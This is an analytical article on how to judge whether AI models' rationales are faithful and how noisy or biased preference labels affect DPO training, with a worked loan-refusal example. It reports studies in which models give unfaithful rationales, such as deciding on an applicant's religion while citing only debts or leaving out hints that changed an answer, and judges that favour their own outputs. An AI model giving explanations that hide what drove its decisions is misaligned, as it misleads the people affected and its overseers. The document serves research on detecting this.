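- Missed payments: "The applicant missed three payments in the past year. The rules allow one, so the application fails."
- New job: "The applicant has held the current job for only four months. Responsible lending depends on a stable income, so the application fails."

In the table below, plausibility matters to a hurried reader who does not check the file. The loan officer has to confirm that the rules permit the refusal, and the applicant wants to know whether paying off debts would get the next application approved.

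| Rationale | Correct facts | Supports refusal | Plausible | Faithful | Useful to officer | Useful to applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Postcode | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missed payments | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| New job | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

For any two of the five qualities, the table includes a rationale that has one but lacks the other. The debt rationale lets the officer confirm the refusal in seconds, but the applicant might spend all their savings on clearing debts and then get refused again. A faithful account of a bad decision will often look like a bad rationale. The postcode rationale, for example, gives no acceptable ground for refusing anybody, which is why an applicant or a regulator would want to read it.

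In the applicant's column, usefulness matches faithfulness, but the two don't always match. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights never reflect what drove the output.

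### Why the text alone cannot settle faithfulness

A judge that read the loan application, the refusal and the debt rationale would find nothing wrong with the rationale. A more capable judge would not help, for the following reason:

1. A labeller that reads only the text gives the same label to the same text.
2. Two models can write the same text, including the same answer, when different things determined their answers.
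3. Whether a rationale is faithful depends on what determined the answer.
4. Therefore, such a label cannot by itself separate a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one.

The first premise is true by definition, as long as "the text" includes everything the labeller sees. A labeller whose verdicts are partly random might label the same text differently on two occasions, but the probability of each label would be the same. The third premise follows from the definition of faithfulness. The remaining premise, that identical texts can have different causes, still needs support.

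Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases deliberately by editing what a model treats as true. One version of the model treated Berlin as the capital of France, and another treated London as the capital. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only to the first. Zaman and Srivastava made some edits in the model's context, where a reader could notice them, and others in its weights, where a reader could not.

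Seeing only the text of the rationales limits how accurately a judge can label preference pairs for faithfulness. Suppose one bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts, another bank's model refuses it because of the postcode, and both models write the same two candidate rationales, one citing the debts and one citing the postcode. The debt rationale is faithful for the first model and the postcode rationale for the second. The judge sees the same pair in both cases and has no basis for choosing differently, so if the two kinds of model are equally common, it will be right half the time on average.

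The two banks' models agree on this application but would disagree about the same applicant at another address. This is consistent with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind many faithfulness tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Even if the assumption is true, the models differ in their behaviour on other inputs, which a single rationale does not show.

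### What a reader can still infer

Real models do not produce identical texts in equal numbers. If faithful rationales are more specific on average, for instance, a labeller that favours specific ones will do better than chance. This is consistent with the argument above, because a labeller can exploit a correlation without detecting its cause. How much it gains depends on how strong the correlation is.

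Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide some indirect evidence. They gave a predictor model another model's answer to a question and asked it to predict that model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. They measured the benefit as

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about the models' behaviour.

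Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family, from starting values of 30% to 36%. They treat the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine tenths of the gain remained, so a labeller that reads the text may find little to distinguish a model's own account from another model's plausible guess. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't test whether anyone could tell the two apart.

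A correlation that holds on average can also fail in a particular case. The debt rationale contains exact figures and the postcode rationale contains none, so a labeller who prefers specificity would choose the debt rationale, which is unfaithful. Training on such labels would also encourage the model to add specific details regardless of what caused its answer, which could weaken the correlation.

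Some rationales contain visible signs of unfaithfulness. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts marked over 300 chains of thought as unfaithful and identified the steps responsible, using signs such as skipped steps. If the written steps lead to 16:10 and the model answers 16:15, something other than those steps probably produced the answer. But the absence of such signs proves little, since the debt rationale has none. The signs aren't conclusive either, because a model might have reasoned carelessly and described that reasoning accurately.

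A model may also need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, so the text must then contain some of the real reasoning. But Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that the text can still leave out things that influenced the answer. In an example that closely resembles the invented loan case, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved one and refused the other. In the refusal, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. In the approval, it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either response.

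These rationales look reasonable individually but suspicious together. Another objection to the visibility argument is therefore that a labeller could look for patterns across many inputs. Arcuschin and colleagues found such a pattern across 2,500 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Their method also detected 85% of the secret biases they planted in another model to test it.

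Arcuschin and colleagues had to rerun the models on paired inputs to find these patterns. In ordinary decisions, religion and postcode vary along with income and debt, so a reader could not easily tell which of them mattered. The average difference of 3.7 points also describes the model's overall tendency and does not show whether religion decided a given refusal, whereas a preference label has to favour one particular rationale over another.

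### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Many tests of faithfulness are counterfactual, and researchers disagree about what they measure. In a typical test, a program inserts a word into the input. If the model's answer changes and its new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might produce its answer and its explanation through separate internal pathways, perhaps with no parameters in common, and the two might still agree on every input tried so far. Passing is therefore always provisional, because the next edit could reveal a mismatch. They also ran existing tests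 on the same 11 models and five tasks and got widely differing results, which would be surprising if the tests all measured the same property.

Part of the dispute is about what faithfulness means. On one definition, a faithful rationale correctly identifies which parts of the input determined the answer, and rerunning the model tests this directly but never completely. A stricter definition requires the rationale to correctly describe the internal computation, which no number of reruns can establish. Parcalabescu and Frank take the stricter view but concede that even with access to the internals, it is unclear how far the parameters behind the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

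Mayne and colleagues take the looser view that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This would satisfy the loan applicant, who only needs to know what would change the decision, but not someone who suspects that a model is deliberately hiding its reasons and behaves differently on untested inputs. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety requires worst-case guarantees.

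A failed faithfulness test can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought failed to acknowledge the hint at least 80% of the time. A common test counts all these cases as unfaithful, but Zaman and Srivastava argue that many are only incomplete, since any explanation in words must leave things out. Other tests rated many of the same chains of thought as faithful, including more than half of them for some models.

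They also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of acknowledging the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata, extra attempts made little difference. So some omissions do seem to be a matter of selection. But a reader usually sees only one response, and a rationale that leaves out the deciding factor will mislead them whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

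A set of explanations known to be faithful would help to settle which tests work, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot provide one. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them, and human judges measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Researchers who train models for faithfulness have adjusted their terms accordingly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) calls its training examples "pseudo-faithful", and *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) says its preference pairs reward self-consistency.

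The edited models partly substitute for ground truth, because the edit determines which explanation should be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava used them to check seven faithfulness metrics, counting how often each scored the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and no metric beat that on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable metric, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the chain of thought is paraphrased, was significantly better than guessing in five of eight comparisons.

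These results probably make some metrics look worse than they are. Metrics that give only a yes or no scored close to zero because ties counted as failures. The edits also did not always work. On the analogy task, the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, so the ground truth there is doubtful. The main tests used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but versions with up to 72 billion showed no consistent improvement.

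### What a labeller needs for each quality

| Quality | Least that the labeller must have access to |
|---|---|
| Factual correctness | The rationale, the input and a reliable source for claims about the wider world |
| Logical support | The rationale, the answer and any rules or premises that connect them |
| Plausibility | The rationale, and either its intended readers or good evidence of what convinces them |
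| Faithfulness | Reruns of the model on altered inputs or access to its internals; on the stricter definition, the internals |
| Usefulness | The results of readers, or of a tested stand-in for them, doing the task with and without the rationale |

A labeller can meet these minimum requirements and still judge badly. In *C2-Faith*, judges overestimated how complete a chain of thought was when steps were missing, although the gaps could be found in the text.

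An answer key is not enough to judge any of the five, because it contains only the right answer. To judge usefulness, a labeller sometimes needs access to the model as well as to readers. For example, to find out whether the debt rationale helps the loan applicant, someone has to run the model again on the application with the debts paid off.

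## Whether a label rewards the intended quality

A labeller can have everything it needs to judge a quality, and its labels can still teach the model something else. Each label covers a whole rationale, and two rationales usually differ in several ways at once. Here are two more rationales for refusing the loan:

- Rationale C: "The applicant pays £1,350 a month towards debts out of an income of £3,000, which is 45%. The rules allow 40% at most. The application therefore fails."
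- Rationale D: "Given the debts and what the rules allow for someone on this income, it fails."

Suppose the labeller chooses C over D. C cites figures from the file, its steps are easier to follow, and it is nearly twice as long as D. The labeller may have chosen C for its evidence, its clarity, its length or any combination of the three, so the one label has seven possible explanations. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, call this attribution ambiguity. The DPO loss cannot resolve the ambiguity because it does not include the reason for the label.

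To see what the label leaves open, suppose the labeller's hidden score is a weighted sum,

r = w_e · evidence + w_c · clarity + w_l · length

and C has one unit more of each feature than D. Labels on this pair can only reveal the total of the three weights. If the total is 2, the labeller may care only about evidence, only about length, or a little about everything. These labellers disagree, however, about a short rationale that cites the file and an equally clear, longer one that does not. If those two also differ by one unit in each direction, the labeller that cares only about evidence prefers the short one with probability 0.88, and the one that cares only about length prefers it with probability 0.12.

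A few pairs in which the rationale with better evidence is also the shorter one would settle the question, whereas more pairs like C and D would not. Such pairs are probably rare unless someone deliberately includes them, since citing evidence takes words. Anyone trying to infer the rewarded criteria from a finished dataset also needs them. Without them, the model may learn whichever feature is easiest to produce, and writing more is usually easier than finding the figure that decides the case.

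### Random and systematic errors

Uncertainty about which feature a label rewards matters more when unintended features change some of the labels. The harm then depends on whether the wrong labels follow a pattern.

Suppose that 90% of careful readers would prefer C to D. If a labeller reproduces their choices but flips 20% of the labels at random, C wins with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

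DPO fits a preference p when its margin equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The flips reduce that margin from 2.20 to 1.05, but it stays positive, so training still favours C. In general, a flip rate of ε changes a true preference p to 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5). If ε is below 0.5, random flips move every preference closer to 0.5 but don't reverse any.

If 90% of careful readers would prefer the shorter rationale in a pair, but the labeller always picks the longer one, the labels give the shorter rationale a preference of 0 instead of 0.9. Training then pushes the model the wrong way on every such pair. A milder bias, where the labeller picks the longer text 80% of the time regardless of quality, also reverses the sign of the margin. The preference for the shorter rationale is then 0.2, and the margin is −1.39.

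Both kinds of labeller can have the same overall error rate, so telling them apart requires counting errors separately for pairs where the longer rationale is better and pairs where the shorter one is better. A judge's preference for its own writing is also a systematic error.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Most pairs in a dataset have a single label, so the data make every preference look certain. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO's loss then keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, because under the Bradley-Terry model a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite gap between the two scores. The setting β can slow this process but cannot change its endpoint. A model with enough parameters to fit each pair separately will fit wrong labels as closely as right ones.

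Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, builds some doubt into the loss. Write m for the margin β · (h_chosen − h_rejected) and ε for the assumed share of flipped labels. Then

conservative loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

The last term is the loss the pair would have if its label were reversed, weighted by ε, the probability that the label is wrong. When ε is 0.2, the total loss is smallest at σ(m) = 0.8, so training stops increasing the margin m at about 1.39.

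This limits overconfidence but does not recover the true preference. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead of adding it:

robust loss = [ −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) + ε · log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Let L be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with the correct label, and L′ the loss with the label swapped. A correct label occurs with probability 1 − ε and contributes ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε). A flipped label occurs with probability ε and contributes ((1 − ε)L′ − εL) / (1 − 2ε). In the average, the L′ terms cancel and the L terms add up to L, so the expected loss is the same as with clean labels.

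The table shows the result of applying each loss to the pair with a true preference of 0.9, assuming many labels for that pair or for other pairs that the model treats the same way.

| Loss | Labels | Learned preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Clean | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| DPO | 20% flipped | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 20% flipped | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 20% flipped | 0.90 | 2.20 |

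The flips have already moved the preference towards 0.5, and the conservative loss moves it closer still. The robust loss corrects for the flips but needs more pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound, for a simplified class of models, in which the error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The robust loss also keeps increasing a pair's margin, however large it already is, because the pair's weight in the gradient stays above ε / (1 − 2ε), or one third at a flip rate of 20%. It therefore relies on the labels of similar pairs to limit the margin.

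Both losses assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. To see what happens when that assumption fails, note that the robust loss in effect estimates the true preference as

(observed preference − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For the random flips, this gives the correct value, (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. For the labeller that picks the longer text 80% of the time, the observed preference for a better but shorter rationale is 0.2, and the formula gives 0, so the correction turns a strong preference for the wrong rationale into certainty. The conservative loss gives 0.32, which is less extreme but still below 0.5 and so favours the wrong rationale. Choosing another value of ε below 0.5 doesn't help, because the same value applies to the pairs that the labeller gets right.

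In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several losses under both kinds of error, though they trained an image generator rather than a language model. In one condition, a vision-language model supplied most of the labels and agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. In the other, the researchers flipped 20% of the human labels at random. They scored the resulting images with PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human preferences.

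| Loss | Labels from a model | Human labels with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| Conservative DPO | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| IPO, which uses a squared loss | 21.52 | 21.51 |
| Distributionally robust DPO, which guards against the worst case | 21.63 | 21.66 |

All three alternatives scored higher than plain DPO under random flips but lower under the model's labels. This would be expected if the model's errors followed a pattern, and Pham and colleagues found recurring patterns in the disagreements. But plain DPO scored higher with the model's mistakes than with the same share of random ones, so systematic error is not always more harmful than random error. The model may have erred mainly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, whereas random flips also affect pairs with an obvious winner. The differences are small. They exceed the variation between repeated rounds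 of image sampling (a standard deviation of about 0.01), but that figure does not include variation between training runs.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested conservative DPO on text with very noisy labels from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. On a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the probe for a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with the human label for about 58% of pairs. The researchers compared a model trained on the probe's labels with one trained on the original labels. As they raised ε from 0 to 0.4, close to the probe's real error rate, the probe-trained model's losses fell from 63% to 32.8% of comparisons, but its wins rose only from 17% to 24.6%. Ties made up three quarters of the improvement. The higher ε seems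 to have limited the damage from wrong labels more than it helped the model recover the human preferences.

Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model, then train the language model until the differences between its log-ratios, multiplied by β, match the differences between the reward model's scores. These targets are finite, so the margin doesn't keep growing without limit. Since a single reward model may have learned the labeller's bias, a more cautious version uses several and maximises the worst-case improvement across them. Both versions did significantly better than DPO on biased data and about as well on unbiased data. The cautious version needs at least one reward model that reasonably approximates the true preferences, which may be hard to obtain if all of them learn from labels that reward length.

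### Correcting labels with a small trusted set

None of these losses contains any information about which labels are wrong. A developer can supply some by asking people to label a random sample of the pairs. Pham and colleagues combine such a sample with cheap labels in a method called debiased DPO, or DeDPO. Its loss has three parts:

loss = (average loss over all pairs, with the judge's labels)
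+ (average loss over the trusted pairs, with people's labels)
− (average loss over the trusted pairs, with the judge's labels)

Because the trusted pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, the two parts that use the judge's labels cancel on average, leaving the loss that human labels would have given. This holds however bad the judge is, but the estimate is less noisy with a better judge because there is less to correct.

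Pham and colleagues show that the same loss results from changing the target labels. Untrusted pairs keep the judge's label. For a trusted pair,

target = judge's label + (all pairs / trusted pairs) · (person's label − judge's label)

In a hypothetical set of 5,000 pairs of rationales, people have labelled 1,250, and a judge labels every pair by picking the longer rationale. The shorter rationale is better in 1,000 of the pairs. A label of 1 means that the shorter one wins, so the judge gives all 1,000 a label of 0. About 750 of them have no human label and keep the 0, while the other 250 get a target of 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4. The average over the 1,000 pairs is then 250 × 4 / 1,000 = 1, which is correct. In the other 4,000 pairs, the judge and the people agree, so the labels stay the same.

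The correction did not require anyone to know that length was the problem. But it needs enough trusted examples of each pattern, and a pattern that affects only 20 pairs would appear in about five trusted examples.

In the main experiments, people labelled a quarter of 5,000 image pairs and a vision-language model labelled the rest. Training the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the human-labelled pairs gave a PickScore of 21.76. Adding the vision-language model's labels lowered the score to 21.71 under plain DPO but raised it to 21.91 with DeDPO's correction, about the same as using human labels for every pair (21.88). On a second dataset, DeDPO's PickScore was slightly lower than plain DPO's, at 21.66 against 21.69.

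The clearest result comes from varying the number of synthetic labels while holding the human ones at about 1,200. Plain DPO did best with 8,000 synthetic labels, at 21.82, and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, as one would expect when errors from the same judge do not average out. DeDPO stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

The correction works less well when the model being trained supplies the labels. A model that has already learned from the trusted pairs tends to agree with the people who labelled them, so there is little disagreement to correct. With a larger generator, the gain over plain DPO was 0.22 using the vision-language model's labels and 0.02 using the generator's own.

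Galatolo and Beloucif use trusted labels differently, training the probe on 500 labelled pairs and then using it to label 50,000 more. For four of the five language models they tested, this beat DPO on the 500 pairs alone. The advantage disappeared once the comparison model had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. Their method has no correction step, so if the chosen responses in the 500 pairs are longer, the probe can learn to prefer length and apply that preference to all 50,000.

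DeDPO has a related limit. It makes the labels agree, on average, with those of the trusted people, but those people's labels are ambiguous too. If people choose C over D for its evidence, the corrected labels will still favour longer rationales wherever evidence and length go together. None of these experiments tested DeDPO on text.

### Building pairs around a criterion

Wang and colleagues address attribution ambiguity when they make the pairs. Their method, Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis (CAPS), starts with a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and models of several sizes write 20 responses to each prompt.

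Two judges each score every response three times from 1 to 10, and the method uses each judge's median score. The criterion judge scores how well the response meets the criterion. The blind judge, which does not see the criterion, scores the response's overall quality. Neither score is enough alone, because meeting the criterion may not improve an answer to this particular prompt, and a response can be good for reasons unrelated to the criterion.

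#### The activation test

To check that the criterion matters for a prompt, Wang and colleagues split the responses into those with a criterion score above 7 and those below 7. They drop any response that scores exactly 7 and require at least two responses in each group. Then they compare the groups' blind scores using Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

d = (average blind score of the group that meets the criterion − average of the other group) / pooled standard deviation

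If the blind scores are 7, 8 and 9 in one group and 6, 7 and 8 in the other, the averages differ by 1 and the pooled standard deviation is 1, so d is 1. The method keeps prompts for which d is between 0.5 and 2.0. A lower value suggests that the criterion hardly matters for that prompt, as with a rule about citing legal sources applied to a short story. A higher value often means that the difference is trivial, for example because some responses are in the wrong language. It can also be an artefact of identical scores within each group. With scores of 7, 7 and 7 against 6, 6 and 6, the averages still differ by 1, but the standard deviation is zero, so d is infinite.

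Calculating d from the criterion scores would be circular, since those scores define the groups. The blind scores provide a separate check to the extent that the two judges are independent.

#### The attribution ratio

A criterion can matter for a prompt on average while a particular pair differs mainly in something else. For each pair, Wang and colleagues therefore calculate

attribution ratio = criterion gap / (the larger of the criterion gap and the blind gap)

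where each gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Both gaps must be positive, and the ratio must be at least 0.6.

One of their legal examples is a pair that passes. A painter borrows 200,000 yuan in the name of an unregistered studio, and the question is whether the lender can demand full repayment from the painter personally. Both responses correctly answer yes, so checking them against an answer key would not show which rationale is better. The chosen response cites the article of China's Civil Code that makes founders of such organisations liable for the organisations' debts. The rejected one relies on a company-law rule that does not apply because the studio is not a registered company. The criterion judge gives them 9 and 5, and the blind judge gives them 9 and 7. With gaps of 4 and 2, the ratio is 4 / 4, or 1 (the exact formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator).

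Suppose another pair gets criterion scores of 8 and 6 and blind scores of 9 and 4. The gaps are 2 and 5, and their ratio is 0.4. The criterion seems to account for too little of the overall difference, so the method discards the pair.

The chosen response must also have a blind score of at least 6, the blind gap must be between 1 and 5, and no response may appear in more than two pairs. The method ranks the surviving pairs by the ratio multiplied by the blind gap and keeps up to five for each prompt and criterion. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on these pairs, without using the criterion or the scores.

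#### Results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 general-purpose CAPS pairs. Its strict score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 25.7% to 35.0%, compared with 32.3% after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs. In law, training on 6,158 pairs based on about 2,000 provisions of Chinese statutes raised the model's score on PLawBench from 41.3 to 47.9, compared with 44.9 for the human-labelled pairs. In medicine, about 2,000 CAPS pairs did as well as the 35,000 human-labelled ones.

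These comparisons change the prompts and responses as well as the labels. The ablations, which draw on a single pool of responses for each domain, give a better idea of what the checks contribute:

| How the researchers selected pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| At random | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| With the blind judge only | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| With the criterion judge only | 31.00 | 44.10 |
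| Full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| CAPS without the ranking | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| Also without the attribution ratio | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| Also without the activation test | 28.67 | 46.21 |

Using both judges worked better than using either alone. On PLawBench, removing the ranking, the ratio and the activation test still left CAPS with about three quarters of its gain, so most of the benefit there must come from other parts of the method, such as writing prompts around statutes. In medicine, removing the ratio lowered the score from 45.30 to 44.62, compared with a starting score of 41.53.

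The checks appear to matter more on IFBench, but each score comes from a single training run. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies about 300 prompts and a standard error of roughly 2.7 points per score. A two-point difference between neighbouring rows could easily be noise.

#### What the checks let through

A minimum ratio of 1 requires only that the criterion gap be at least as large as the blind gap. If a pair has a criterion gap of 4 and a blind gap of 2, the criterion judge may have rewarded better evidence while the blind judge's 2 points were for length. The pair would pass even though the evidence did not affect its overall score. The activation test makes this less likely across a group of responses but cannot rule it out for a single pair. Wang and colleagues treat the ratio as a way to rank pairs, not as a measure of how much of the preference is due to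 the criterion.

The cut-off is also lenient. The scores are whole numbers and the groups lie on either side of 7, so the criterion gap is always at least 2. Therefore, only pairs with a blind gap of 4 or 5, the two largest possible values, can fail the ratio test.

The ranking does little to isolate the criterion either. Multiplying the ratio by the blind gap always gives the smaller of the two gaps, so the top pairs are those in which both scores differ a lot. A confounder that moves both scores equally can therefore help a pair get selected. Suppose one response is better than another by 1 point in evidence and 1 point in overall quality, but it is also much longer, and both judges add 3 points for length. The gaps become 4 and 4, the ratio is 1, and the pair outranks one with gaps of 2 and 2 that length did not affect.

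In one published example, the prompt asks for several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion calls for varied and complete alternatives. The chosen response offers ten phrases and the rejected one offers five. Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to variety, and the ten phrases are more varied, but a model could equally learn from this pair to write longer lists.

The two judges could plausibly share a bias because both are DeepSeek-V3.2 with different prompts. Wang and colleagues replaced the blind judge with three models from other companies on a sample of 50 pairs. The new ratios correlated with the old ones at 0.83 to 0.84, and the top 30% of pairs stayed the same. This suggests that the selection does not depend on biases specific to one model, but it does not rule out a bias that all the models share, such as a bias toward length. The ratio is capped at 1,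 so many pairs may tie at the top, which would make the overlap weaker evidence.

CAPS is also limited for rationales because it discards any pair in which the response that meets the criterion looks worse overall. In the loan case, the postcode rationale was faithful but gave no acceptable reason for refusal. Even if the criterion judge had the results of the reruns and scored that rationale highly, the blind judge would probably prefer the debt rationale, and CAPS would discard the pair. The method suits qualities that make a rationale look better to a reader, and faithfulness does not always do that.

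It is also expensive. The roughly 2,000 medical pairs took about 5.4 million judge calls and cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900. That is 80 to 95 cents a pair, close to the price of a cheap human label.

### Attaching written reasons to the labels

Another remedy is to tell the model why one response won. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a written reason to each preference pair and train the model to produce it. What they call a rationale explains the label, not the answer to the prompt, so "reason" is the clearer word here. Their loss for one pair is

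loss = −log σ(m) − γ · log π(reason | prompt, both responses, which one won)

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The added term, weighted by γ (2 in the main experiments), rewards the model for giving the reason a high probability. For the pair of loan rationales, a reason might be "C is better because it cites the applicant's figures". Learning to write this sentence is meant to make the model cite figures in its own rationales too, but the loss doesn't ensure that it will.

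On one dataset, DPO with reasons needed 3,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate against the starting model, while plain DPO needed 9,000. In direct comparisons on two datasets, the model trained with reasons beat the plain DPO model more than 60% of the time.

GPT-4o judged these comparisons and was prompted to choose the response that was more "helpful, harmless, and concise". On the first dataset, the average output length was 364 for the model trained with reasons and 2,021 for the plain DPO model. Many of the reasons included praise for concise answers, so the training may have taught the model to be concise, which the judge was told to reward. That would be a partial success, because the stated reasons would have changed the behaviour they were meant to change, but it would make the win rates a poor guide to overall quality. Accuracy on a set of trivia questions differed much less, at 35.7%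 against 34.9%. On a separate benchmark that adjusts for length, the models trained with reasons still did better than the plain DPO models.

The reasons are doubtful evidence of why a response won. Language models wrote them after the labels existed, and in most of the experiments that model was the one Just and colleagues were about to train. A model that knows which response won can always find something to praise in it. Just and colleagues print two reasons for the same label, on a question about which organs secrete hormones, that contradict each other about the losing response. When asked for a general reason, the model praised the winner for answering directly and faulted the loser for "excessive detail". When asked for a detailed reason, it praised the winner's detailed explanation and faulted the loser for naming no specific hormones.

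The theoretical analysis in the same work does not exclude such reasons. It measures how much a reason reveals about which response won, so a reason that always supports the winner gets the maximum value even if it doesn't name the real cause. For example, if the labeller chose C for its length, an attached reason that praises C's evidence still predicts the label perfectly.

Just and colleagues tested low-quality reasons. When they shuffled the reasons so that each belonged to a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons and lost 99%. When they rewrote the reasons to mean the opposite, it won 10% and lost 87%. The content of the reasons clearly affects training, but these are gross errors, and the 99% loss rate suggests that training the model to write irrelevant text made its answers worse in general. Machine-written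 data is more likely to contain plausible reasons that credit the wrong feature. To test their effect, one could label pairs by length alone, attach reasons that praise the evidence, and measure whether the trained model cites more evidence or just writes more.

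## Models that label their own work

The cheapest labeller is the model in training. It needs no annotators, answer key or second model, and developers can run it as often as they like. But it may share the faults of the rationales it labels, because it wrote them. Other labellers can share those faults too, depending on how closely they are related to the writer:

- Same weights: one model writes the rationales and then judges them under a different prompt.
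- Earlier or later version: further training separates the labeller from the writer, or one of them learned from the other's outputs.
- Same family: one developer made both models, probably from overlapping data, but they differ in size or generation.
- Unrelated: different developers made the two models from different data.

It is hard to confirm that two models are unrelated, because developers rarely publish their training data and many models have learned from text generated by a few leading ones. For example, LLM-jp-4 and gpt-oss-120b come from different organisations, but gpt-oss-120b generated most of LLM-jp-4's fine-tuning data and then judged its preference pairs.

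### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text higher than the text's quality warrants. A strong model that picks its own rationale over a weaker model's in 70% of pairs may be choosing the better rationale every time. Researchers need a separate estimate of quality to tell whether the model is biased.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, got this estimate from two other models. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, and GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. If the average scores of two answers differed by no more than 0.25, the researchers treated them as equally good. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time. The measure is

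self-preference bias = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times. For the baseline ρ₀, the judge compared answers from two other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target, and ρ₀ is the share in which it picked the target both times.

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. More capable models were not reliably less biased.

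The quality estimate is rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin within which two answers count as equal. Three experts also grouped 1,000 answers by quality. The sample was chosen to be difficult, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues intend. It includes every pair of other models' answers in both orders, so ρ₀ is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict both times. This corrects for a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first, but not for a preference for some style. A judge that writes numbered lists and prefers them would show a positive bias even if it didn't favor its own work as such. The distinction between favoring a style and favoring its own work hardly matters for training, since the labels would reward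 the model's own habits either way.

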